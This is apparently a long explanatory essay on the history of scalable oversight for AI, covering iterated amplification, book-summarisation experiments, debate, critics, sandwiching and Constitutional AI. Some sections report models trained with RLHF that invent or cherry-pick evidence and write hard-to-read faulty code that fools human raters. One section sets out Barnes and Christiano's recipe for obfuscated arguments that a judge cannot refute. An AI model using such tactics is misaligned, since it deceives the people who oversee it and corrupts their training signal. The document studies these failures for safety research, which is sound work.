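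Training started at the lowest level of the tree, with contractors writing summaries of passages near the beginning of each book for the model to imitate. Contractors then compared pairs of the model's summaries. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train the summarizer with reinforcement learning, with the usual penalty for drift. Once the passage summaries looked reasonable, the researchers used them as input for chapter summaries and repeated the process. Later they trained on tasks from the entire tree. Starting at a higher level would have wasted raters' time, because nobody can write a good chapter summary from bad passage summaries.

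The model received a separate reward for each summary. The reward for a passage summary did not depend on whether it later helped the model write a better chapter summary, so the model had no direct incentive to keep a small detail that would matter in the final scene.

The experiment also tested comparisons against demonstrations more fairly than the Reddit work had. There, the imitating model had learned from summaries that posters had written hastily, whereas here trained contractors supplied both kinds of data. On passages, a model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Comparisons were also about three times as fast to collect.

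### How good the book summaries were

Wu and colleagues evaluated the results on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, all too recent for GPT-3 to have seen. Two contractors read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and then rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15 per cent scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got those scores too, but were much better on average.

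The weaker summaries read like lists of events, and the model often confused characters. The novel *In an Instant* is narrated by the ghost of Finn, a girl killed in a car crash. One summary of it, which scored 2, said the crash had killed her best friend.

The full summaries also scored well below the model's work on any single task in the tree, because errors from every level carried through to the last level. Leike and colleagues had left open whether errors would build up in this way, and here they did over only four levels.

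Training on the upper levels of the tree helped less than one might expect. A model trained on only the opening passages of each book and the one summary above them did about as well on whole books as a model trained on the full tree. This is encouraging because it means that skill at the lower levels carried over to the higher ones. But the last version of the largest model, which had trained the longest, was noticeably worse than the version before it, and the researchers couldn't explain why or rule out a bug. They also found that raters agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. An overseer who relies on poor assistants gives a poor training signal, which is a problem for any version of amplification.

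### Where the two methods meet

Wu and colleagues called their approach a specific instance of iterated amplification, with some differences. Using H for the human and X for the model, as in the 2018 paper, the two compare as follows:

| | Amplification in 2018 | The book experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who splits the task | H | A program that cuts up the text |
| Who does the parts | Copies of X | The best model so far |
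| What H does with the parts | Combines them into an answer | Writes a summary from them, or picks the better of two |
| What X trains on | The team's answers | The written summaries, then a reward model fitted to H's choices |
| What the trained X can do alone | Answer the whole question | Write one summary in the tree |

At the level of passages, a contractor reads the text and judges two summaries, as in the Reddit experiment, so there is no amplification. Amplification begins one level up, where the contractor depends on summaries that the model wrote. If the contractor writes a chapter summary from these summaries and the model learns to imitate it, that is a step of imitative amplification. It is a step of approval-based amplification if the contractor instead compares two chapter summaries and the model trains on the resulting reward, which is learned and optimised with the same methods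 as in RLHF. The two methods can therefore work together in one training run, with real people and a task much messier than computing powers of a permutation.

Unlike X in the 2018 experiments, the trained model couldn't do the whole task in one step. It had to write more than 220 separate summaries for each new book. Wu and colleagues considered distilling the whole tree into one model, but that model would have had to read a whole book at once, and GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words.

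A more serious gap is that the assistants did part of the summarising for the rater but didn't help check the result. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model, seeing only that passage, wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A chapter summary that repeats this error is faithful to its input, and raters were told to judge it against that input alone. An assistant that helped with evaluation could have found the original scene and shown it to the rater.

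The researchers would have preferred an arrangement of this kind, in which the rater judges each summary against the book and uses the model's summaries as an aid. They thought it might have reduced the build-up of errors, but it would have complicated their software and made the raters' work harder. They also said that their method counts as recursive reward modelling if the lower-level summaries are seen as helping the rater evaluate the higher-level ones. These summaries saved raters from reading the book, but without reading it, raters could not tell when the summaries were wrong.

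The program also divided every book by length, regardless of content. The experiment therefore didn't test whether people or models can think of the right subquestions, which amplification requires them to do. Dividing by length suits books fairly well because a chapter summary is nearly always useful for summarising the whole book. It works badly when a dull detail in chapter two of a mystery matters in chapter thirty, or when a resentment builds through hints too small for any chapter summary to mention.

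In one informal test, Wu and colleagues gave the model a question about the book at every step and told it to answer or, if it couldn't, to keep any relevant information. The final text correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. However, a program still selected the text the model read at each step, and every new question required running the whole tree again. Wu and colleagues left open whether a model could learn to split up hard real-world tasks.

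## Why amplification stalled, 2018–2022

The book experiment was the closest OpenAI came in these years to amplification with real people. No one followed it with a system in which people chose the subquestions and the model learned to answer the whole question, and interest in amplification fell. The discussion site LessWrong's index of posts on iterated amplification lists 35 from 2018 and 2019 but only 13 from 2021 and 2022, although several of the earlier ones were reposts of older essays.

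Amplification stalled partly because RLHF had to come first and took longer than planned. Christiano recalled that he had meant to finish RLHF for language models in the first half of 2018 and build a first amplification prototype around the end of that year. He had already tried RLHF on an older kind of language model in mid-2017, but the results were too poor to pursue. Both steps took about 2.5 times as long as he expected, which, counting from 2017, moves the prototype to roughly 2021, the year of the book paper. The delay does not explain why so little came afterwards. By then, amplification faced several serious objections, some from Christiano.

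### Helpers with one day each

In March 2018, Christiano offered money for objections to his approach. According to *Prize for probable problems*, Wei Dai received $5,000 for points about how hard it is to learn *corrigibility* in small pieces, where corrigibility is roughly a willingness to accept correction. Another commenter received $3,000 for arguing that making a team of agents more secure against attack than its individual members would be harder than it seems.

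Yudkowsky's critique followed in May. Christiano had described amplification without distillation to him as people who each live for one day, pass messages to one another and have no idea of the whole. Yudkowsky compared them to good people operating the parts of a computer by hand, and argued that their goodness wouldn't carry over to a program none of them understood.

Christiano answered that he wasn't relying on the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, such as a search for whatever wins the most approval. He wanted to start with weak agents that did no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that added ability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still together carry out a harmful search, and that amplification would fail if they did.

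Yudkowsky also doubted that such a team would be competent. He imagined agents who start the day knowing arithmetic and understand algebra by the end of it, and questioned how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that depends on advanced calculus. He suspected they could do it only by mechanically carrying out the steps of a smarter program they didn't understand. The team would then have the ability, but its members' good intentions would no longer keep it safe.

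Christiano thought even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He attributed his disagreement with Yudkowsky to different views about how far thinking can be split up, and proposed to settle it by finding simple tasks on which they would predict different results. They couldn't test Yudkowsky's own example, inventing a new algorithm, because it was far beyond the machine learning of 2018.

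They disagreed less about distillation. Yudkowsky was most interested in copying people exactly, because it avoids a problem with training for approval. Suppose developers reward a model for writing programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that a program solves the cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals. A perfect copy of a trustworthy programmer would write only what the programmer would have written.

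Copying someone perfectly can be harder than outperforming them. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A model able to copy people that closely might already be dangerous, while a less exact copy could differ from the original in ways that nobody could detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, but said his approach instead depended on giving the overseer enough insight into a model's reasoning to notice a hidden purpose, and on making the model behave acceptably even in rare situations. If either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that the approach was doomed.

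Others in the discussion disagreed about whether small steps made this easier. One argument for small steps was that the overseer is always nearly as capable as the model in training, so developers never have to align a very powerful system from scratch. The likely reply was that even the first step needs a learning system powerful enough to develop dangerous aims.

The book experiment mildly supports Yudkowsky's objection, since even careful raters higher up the tree couldn't notice the misread request for a dance. A full version of amplification would let them ask about the original scene, but someone would first have to suspect a mistake.

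### Ought and very short subtasks

Ought studied *factored cognition*, the idea that people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small pieces, each of which somebody can handle without seeing the rest. Christiano and Yudkowsky had disagreed about whether this would work and left the question unresolved. Ought concentrated on pieces that could be finished quickly.

The LessWrong question *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?* states that the attempts failed and that this made many people pessimistic about factored cognition. It gives no measurements and nobody answered it, so it is evidence more about opinion than about the experiments. Ought had not dropped factored cognition by September 2022, when it announced a "lab meeting" on it.

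The same post argues that amplification doesn't require quick subtasks, so a failure with quick subtasks needn't count against amplification. This is correct as far as the definition goes, since $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ doesn't limit how long H may think. A planner who can't compare tunnel costs in ten minutes may manage it in a day.

But training data takes longer to collect when subtasks are longer. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano had limited the helpers to a day because developers couldn't collect enough examples of month-long work. Ten thousand examples, about as many as the toy experiments of 2018 needed, would take one person less than a working year at ten minutes each, about 40 years at eight hours each, and about 800 years at a month each. If amplification fails only with very short subtasks, it could still work with longer ones, but training it would take more human labor.

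The book experiment suggests that subtasks of a few minutes each can produce something useful when a program divides the work. Ought wanted to know whether people could divide harder problems themselves.

### One flaw in a thousand steps

Experiments on debate led to a more precise objection. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Filan in 2021 that debate was "pretty closely related" to amplification. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, described the first experiments in February 2020. The researchers wanted non-experts to get correct answers from experts.

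Barnes and Christiano reported further results that December in *Debate update*. People debated physics problems, such as what happens to a ball on a string, in front of judges. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the problems were hard for them. Dishonest debaters used familiar tricks, such as making an ambiguous claim and choosing its meaning later, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. To counter ambiguous claims, the new rules let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that claim. With AI debaters, a saved copy of the debater would answer instead.

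None of the new rules prevented what Barnes and Christiano called *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step is wrong.

Suppose that Alice defends the tunnel report with an argument of 1,000 steps. Every step has to be right, and one is wrong. Bob has other reasons to think that the report is unsound, but he can't find the bad step. H has time to check ten steps. There is a 99 per cent chance that all ten are right, and they would all be right if the argument were sound. If H starts out thinking that a sound argument and one with a single flaw are equally likely, then after $k$ randomly chosen steps have proved correct,

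$$P(\text{sound}) = \frac{1}{2 - k/1000}.$$

If H checks ten steps and finds them all correct, this rises from 50 per cent to 50.25 per cent. It reaches 67 per cent after 500 correct steps and 90 per cent after almost 900.

Repeatedly splitting the argument in half doesn't help either. That worked for the forecast with 1,024 entries because Bob could always tell which half contained the error. Here he has to guess, and his chance of guessing right ten times in a row is about one in a thousand. He can honestly say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which a dishonest Bob could also say about a sound argument.

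Barnes and Christiano gave a recipe for building such arguments. To defend a false claim $F$, choose some statement $A$ that is about as likely to be true as false, and assert both

$$A \quad\text{and}\quad A \Rightarrow F.$$

If $A$ is true, the second assertion is wrong because $F$ is false. If $A$ is false, the first is wrong. Exactly one has a flaw, and a debater who doesn't know whether $A$ is true can't say which. Now defend each assertion $P$ by choosing another uncertain statement $B$ and asserting

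$$B \Rightarrow P \quad\text{and}\quad (B \Rightarrow P) \Rightarrow P.$$

If $P$ is true, both new assertions are true, and if $P$ is false, exactly one of them is false. Ten rounds of splitting, including the one with $A$, produce 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false.

The same problem can arise in amplification. H could ask copies of X about each of the 1,000 steps, and every copy could reply that its step is almost certainly right. Each reply would be reasonable, yet H would be wrong to conclude that the whole argument holds. A comment on Barnes and Christiano's post described the general case as a decomposition containing questions the model can't answer. People can't always tell such a decomposition from a good one without unpacking the whole tree. This fits Christiano and Irving's earlier prediction that amplification and debate would probably fail together.

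It also weakened the original theoretical case for debate, which covered all of PSPACE but assumed perfect debaters. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters can only do polynomial-time work, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, roughly those with a proof short enough to write out in full and check. They still thought debate could verify arguments too long for an unaided person, provided the arguments were small compared with the computation used in training or could survive a few errors.

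The objection is weaker if obfuscated arguments look different from honest ones. Barnes and Christiano gave the example of RSA-2048, a large number whose factors nobody knows. A quick test proves that it has factors, but a dishonest debater can claim that it has none below some number $X$ and none above it, and the opponent won't know which claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular trick to work, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that require a search for factors.

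They found it harder to tell honest physics arguments from dishonest ones. The honest arguments were also long, and judges often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single claim to favour the honest side. One commenter suggested holding a separate debate about whether an argument was suspicious. The reply was that an expert might suspect an argument because of a feeling, gained from solving many physics problems, that the approach will get messy. Such a feeling may be reliable but impossible to justify to a layperson. However, nobody had systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the flaws.

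### Betting on the flaw without finding it

The games in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoid obfuscation by making the debaters write out the complete argument in a form a person could judge, so Alice would have to write out all 1,000 steps.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, found a way to keep splitting the argument without requiring Bob to find the flaw:

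1. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how they depend on one another.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. Alice splits this subclaim, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left.

Alice gains points in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she names its direction correctly, and loses points if she gets it wrong. In the last round, human judgement determines the error. In earlier rounds, the error is the difference between Bob's estimate for a claim and the estimate implied by his new estimates for its parts.

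Arrange the 1,000 steps in three levels of ten. Bob says that exactly one of the first ten parts contains the flaw and that each is equally likely, so he gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being sound. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. If she says that 90 per cent is too low for some part, she has a nine in ten chance of being right and gaining 0.1, and a one in ten chance of being wrong and losing 0.9. On average she gains

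$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who can keep her average gain close to zero in this way, using computation comparable to hers in a technical sense. The upper bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion, so the guarantee is practical only for very small splits, unless Bob actually needs far less computation than the bound allows.

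The proof that an honest Alice can win needs two further assumptions. She must be able to answer every subquestion correctly, and her argument must be *stable*. Let $z$ be the true answers to the subquestions in one split, and let $z'$ be a set of answers in which each has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The split is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$,

$$P(\text{conclusion from } z' \neq \text{conclusion from } z) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

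Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and Alice claims that a majority did. Errors in a quarter of the favourable studies would be enough to overturn the majority, so $\rho = 4$, however many studies there are. If the claim instead needs all of ten subclaims to be true, a single false subclaim makes it false, so $\rho = 10$, the worst possible value for a split into ten. The new game saves work only when $\rho$ is much smaller than the number of subclaims.

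An honest argument of 1,000 necessary steps therefore gets little help. If the rules assume a small $\rho$, Alice may lose even though every step is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accepted this because their game can't distinguish a true conclusion from a false one when both rest on unstable arguments. An early version of their main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision corrected the error.

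In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of how serious the problem was. In her view, the difficulty had always been to accept good long arguments while rejecting bad ones, because a judge could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the new game solved the original examples.

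Irving noted in that discussion that the result also requires Bob to know roughly what Alice knows, which is plausible if they are copies of one model but not if Alice is much stronger. Irving also accepted that consistent human biases could undermine the result. Nobody yet knows how often real questions have stable arguments, although Brown-Cohen and Irving showed that enough independent evidence can provide a stable argument.

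### What a model knows but can't justify

Obfuscated arguments are a problem even for conclusions that people could in principle verify step by step. Some of what a model knows may have no supporting argument that people could check this way. Christiano used the term *inaccessible information* for things a model knows but developers can't get it to report reliably, because they can't check its reports.

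Suppose X has read millions of sentences in a language H doesn't speak, and has learned that a certain phrase is usually sarcastic. Asking copies of X smaller questions doesn't help H much, because every copy relies on the same impression. To derive the answer step by step, H and the copies would have to go back to the sentences, split them in half, summarise what each half suggests and combine the summaries. Christiano thought the intermediate results of this kind of learning would be too large for X to memorise and too laborious to work out again when answering a question.

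This affects safety as well as ability. A transit reviewer might recommend a tunnel based on consequences it predicts from patterns in thousands of earlier projects. The reviewer needs to mention any consequence the council would dislike, but the council has no way to check whether it has left one out. Barnes and Christiano thought that getting models to report all the information they have was a key step for alignment.

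Their next idea was *imitative generalisation*, in which developers would look for a set of written assumptions about the world rather than ask X directly for an answer. H would have to find the assumptions plausible and be able to use them to predict the available data well. X would then learn to answer as H would given those assumptions. Christiano saw this as continuous with amplification but acknowledged that it didn't cover every case.

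Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike took over his team. Although the move came soon after the paper on obfuscated arguments, Christiano denied in an online discussion that it was a judgment on amplification. He wrote that he had stopped doing theory for a while to help get applied work going, and that his return wasn't due to a new conclusion that the algorithms weren't ready.

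Until mid-2017, Christiano thought it plausible that something like amplification would work without too many big changes. By early 2018, he believed that it needed more fundamental additions. He had therefore stopped expecting the basic method to be enough before the October 2018 paper appeared.

Christiano also applied an unusually strict standard. He looked for any plausible situation in which a method would fail badly, and if he found one, he looked for a better method. Irving worried less about these problems, in part because he wanted something good enough to work in practice. Christiano's return to theory is evidence that amplification didn't meet his own standard, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the method would have improved the systems OpenAI could build.

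### Models a hundred times too small

A comment on Christiano's 2023 post about RLHF gives a more practical explanation. Its author had expected debate and decomposition to start working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie, the second largest of the four original GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered, and had been wrong by "about 2 orders of magnitude", or a factor of roughly 100. The comment is almost certainly Christiano's, because it replies in the first person to a critic who had challenged him about his earlier views on RLHF.

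The largest GPT-3 model had less than 100 times as many parameters as Curie. If the estimate refers to parameters, OpenAI had no suitable model when Christiano left. According to the same comment, most of the work meant to follow RLHF hadn't gone well with GPT-3 and seemed to have started working later. Researchers could have waited for larger models and worked in the meantime on methods that suited small ones.

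This explanation fits the book experiment, since better helpers would make fewer of GPT-3's mistakes. Christiano also thought that more capable models would allow larger trees. But a more capable debater can also build longer obfuscated arguments, so larger models alone wouldn't solve that problem.

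## AI help for human judges, 2022–2026

While work on amplification waited for larger models, RLHF still relied on raters who worked alone. As models improved, these raters had to judge longer and harder answers, and they could reward only what looked right to them.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF's problems into tractable and fundamental ones. Better practice can fix a tractable problem, such as raters who cut corners because they are paid per answer. A fundamental problem requires a method other than RLHF or some other safeguard. Two problems with human judgement are fundamental: people judge hard tasks badly even with full information and plenty of time, and models can mislead people into approving bad answers. Approval-based amplification falls between the two kinds of fix, because it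 changes the judge but keeps the rest of the RLHF procedure.

### Raters' errors after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often a model misleads real people. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. Human raters judged each model's outputs before and after RLHF, and the researchers checked their verdicts against known correct answers. Raters had three minutes for each story question, with access to the story, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own test cases.

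After RLHF, raters approved more answers, but the models were barely more accurate. Raters' error rate on programs rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent. On the stories, it rose from 40.8 to 48.2 per cent with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences, and from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, worse than chance, with one built for the task. The models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the stories. Their programs became harder to read, and faulty ones still passed the tests that raters wrote. That last result is unsurprising because the training reward used the two easiest tests for each problem, a choice the researchers made after noticing that raters mostly wrote a couple of simple tests.

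Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs may have caused much of the effect. The training software cut each story off after 482 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about a tenth of the average length, so in most cases the model didn't have enough of the story to determine the right answer. The reward models received none of the story, so they couldn't determine it either, and the model could raise its score only by making its answers more convincing.

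Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story experiments with a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy then rose along with the reward. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't fully explain the original result. They didn't repeat the study with people or rerun the programming task. They found milder problems in that task and would have been somewhat surprised if these explained most of the result. Wen's team replied that cutting long inputs is common, and that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check.

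The human raters had the stories, but the trained models still fooled them more often. The experiment is good evidence that a model learns to bluff when its judge can't check anything, and that this also fools people who can check a little. It is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which the model can usually get a higher reward by being right.

### OpenAI's plan of August 2022

Three months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI already expected unaided human judgement to become inadequate. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu called RLHF the company's main technique for aligning the models it had released. They didn't expect RLHF to be enough for artificial general intelligence, but they described it as "a core building block" for the proposals that most excited them.

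The plan had three parts: training models with human feedback, training models to help people evaluate other models, and training models to do alignment research. For the second part, Leike and his co-authors wanted to use techniques like recursive reward modelling, debate and iterated amplification. They said their main direction at the time was based on recursive reward modelling.

The plan's first example of recursive reward modelling was the book experiment, which is also an example of amplification. Recursive reward modelling is easier to start with than amplification because developers can train an assistant for one narrow evaluation task. The plan also warned that using an assistant to help with evaluation could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant.

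### Critiques from the same model

One narrow way AI can help human judges is by pointing out flaws in the answers they evaluate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to answer requests such as "Summarize the story's setting" and to criticise answers to them. The model learned both tasks by imitating people. In one example, an answer described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

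The researchers then asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of longer passages. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model. Those with help found about 50 per cent more flaws and took little extra time. On the model's own summaries, people with help found something to criticise 78 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those without.

People might have accepted bad critiques, so the researchers also had some people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Others found the flaw 45 per cent of the time with AI help and 27 per cent of the time without it. The summary writers judged 71 per cent of the critiques from assisted people to be valid, compared with 73 per cent of those from unassisted people, so the extra critiques were mostly valid too.

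In the study by Saunders and colleagues, the overseer was a person given several critiques from the same model that wrote some of the summaries. This was an amplification step, although the person didn't choose what to ask. Saunders and colleagues didn't train the summarising model on the assisted judgements, so there was no distillation step. They proposed this training as later work, followed by assistants that help train other assistants, or "critiquers of critiquers".

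Saunders and colleagues also found that the model could detect flaws it didn't describe. They asked it for the probability that an answer contained a flaw and, separately, for a written critique describing the flaw, then used each to choose the better of two answers. On summaries, the probabilities led to better choices than the critiques did, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. They suggested an innocent explanation, that the model might recognise a writer's style and associate it with frequent mistakes. This is a small case of the problem Christiano called inaccessible information, because the model's probability estimates are useful but a judge who relies on written critiques doesn't see them.

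The task was easy enough for a person to finish in about ten minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether critiques help with work that people can't judge alone.

### People who could ask questions

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic let non-experts question a chatbot however they liked. The design follows a proposal by Ajeya Cotra called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then check their results against expert answers.

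One group answered specialised exam questions. The other had five minutes to answer questions about a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and 100 without it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
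| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Bowman and colleagues thus had evidence from real people that a person and a model together can beat the model alone, which the 2018 amplification experiments couldn't provide. Their participants also worked out a simple form of decomposition. On the exam questions, they asked the model for specific facts and definitions before asking about the whole problem. They also asked whether each of the four options was true or false, and cleared the conversation after each one so that an earlier reply couldn't affect the next. A cleared conversation is in effect a fresh copy of the model, so these participants were dividing hard questions among copies, though only one level deep.

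The model stayed fixed throughout, so again there was no distillation. The questions came with four possible answers, which helped participants a lot in deciding what to ask. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which of their methods worked, whereas a real overseer often couldn't. The researchers excluded two participants, one from each group, who had done very well without the model and whom it might not have helped.

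The most serious limit is overconfidence. At the highest possible confidence, the combined vote was right on only 81 per cent of the exam questions and 88 per cent of the story questions. Participants sometimes believed false claims because they sounded plausible and nobody involved knew better. Bowman and colleagues didn't think the method was good enough for high-stakes use.

### Written principles in place of human labels

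A month later, Anthropic published a method that removed people from part of the judging. The company had previously trained an assistant on crowdworkers' judgements of which answers were less harmful. The workers had rewarded evasive answers, and the assistant could get stuck giving them for the rest of a conversation. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human labels for harm with about ten written principles and had a model apply them:

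1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a request for something harmful, such as breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers' software then prompts it to criticise its answer under one of the principles and to rewrite it. This repeats with other principles, and the model trains on the final versions.
2. The resulting model writes two answers to each harmful request. A model picks the one that better fits a principle, and a reward model trains on these choices, mixed with human choices about helpfulness.
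3. Reinforcement learning then works as in RLHF.

Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, at the same level of helpfulness. However, the comparison probably gave the new method an advantage, because these workers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and the older labels had rewarded evasion.

The first step closely resembles one round of imitative amplification, with criticism and rewriting in place of subquestions. But the person contributes a fixed set of written principles and prompts. Nobody splits the request into parts or reacts to the model's replies, and the cycle doesn't continue with a stronger team each time. In the second step, a model judges harm by reading a rule, which makes this step RLHF with AI feedback. Bai and colleagues remarked that ordinary RLHF already goes some way in this direction,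 since the training reward comes from a learned model and not directly from a person.

People can also usually judge whether an answer is harmful. Constitutional AI therefore shows that a model can take over some of the raters' work, but not that it can help them judge what they couldn't judge before. It does make the standard easier to inspect, because ten principles are much easier to read and understand than tens of thousands of labels. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that automating decisions this way could also hide how they are made.

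### Critics trained with RLHF

OpenAI returned to critiques in 2024, this time using RLHF to train the critics. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the critics read model-written code and described its problems. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critics' comments to human ones 63 per cent of the time. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. In ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", the critics found hundreds of errors, even though most of that data wasn't code.

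The overseer is again a person with an assistant. McAleese and colleagues trained the assistant with RLHF, so their setup closely follows the first step of recursive reward modelling. They tested only that one round of help, without the later rounds that would make it recursive.

RLHF may also pass the raters' weaknesses on to the critic, since raters can reward it for reporting a bug that only sounds real. The critics did sometimes invent bugs. A person working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones.

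In 2024, the person mostly filtered out false alarms. This was a smaller contribution than people made in Bowman's experiment two years earlier, where a person and a model together clearly beat either one alone. As models improve, it becomes less clear what the person adds to an amplified team. The team can still improve by using more copies of the model, but then the copies do most of the judging.

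### Debates before a weak judge

Neither a critic nor an ordinary chatbot faces an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge in *consultancy*, which researchers use as a baseline for debate. In consultancy, a single consultant argues for an answer, and a less capable judge can ask it questions. Researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

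*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compares debate with consultancy, using strong language models to argue and weaker ones to judge. Judges were more accurate after debates. The paper describes this result as encouraging but the comparison as not very demanding, because half the time a judge in consultancy hears only the argument for the wrong answer. The researchers did not find stronger evidence for debate, which would have been either a clear advantage over letting the judge answer without any arguments or accuracy as good as that of a judge who could read the source text. They found some evidence that judges become more accurate when the debaters are more capable, which would have to be true for debate to keep working with future models.

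A weak model stood in for the human judge in these tests, and it had no assistants to help it evaluate the arguments, so there was no recursion. Experiments with human judges also found debate more accurate than consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarizes these experiments and attributes many of the errors in human consultancies to consultants obscuring the relevant evidence.

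The judge's accuracy may also be the wrong thing to measure. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a judge who believes whatever a model says. If the model can choose which answer to defend, this judge will usually be right, because current models choose the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time on school mathematics. But this judge provides no oversight, and a model that started lying would not be penalised.

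They proposed measuring how much better a model does by arguing for the truth:

$$\text{advantage} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge assigns to the correct answer after hearing a model defend it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability the judge assigns to the wrong answer after hearing a model defend it. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the advantage is about 0.29. They can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations. For a judge who believes everything, both are 1 and the advantage is zero. The advantage is closer to what matters in training, since a model learns from the difference in reward between answering honestly and dishonestly.

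In a small test with 100 mathematics questions, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that debate gave the truth the largest advantage. A simplified stand-in for RLHF, in which the judge heard one argument and then scored it, did no better than having the judge hear no argument. Consultancy did worse than both, apparently because the judge's questions gave the consultant more chances to mislead.

Bowman's participants had gained a lot from questioning an assistant that was often wrong but wasn't trying to defend wrong answers. A person who consults copies of a model in amplification also relies on the copies not doing this. If the copies favour a particular verdict, further questions may make the person's judgement worse. The test can't show how common this would be, because it used a weak judge and models instructed to lie.

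### When to ask a person

Google DeepMind's researchers now often call the field *amplified oversight*, because "scalable oversight" can also mean checking a very large number of outputs. The name is similar to that of Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, but it also covers critics, debate and Constitutional AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues studied what people can still contribute when an AI system is the better judge on average.

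The task was to decide whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The researchers trained an AI rater to split a sentence into separate claims, search the web for evidence on each, select quotations and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict to measure the rater's confidence.

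On 1,918 sentences, the AI rater was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual people and 80.6 per cent for a majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for the human majority. Giving people just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The gain was small because those sentences made up only about 15 per cent of the set.

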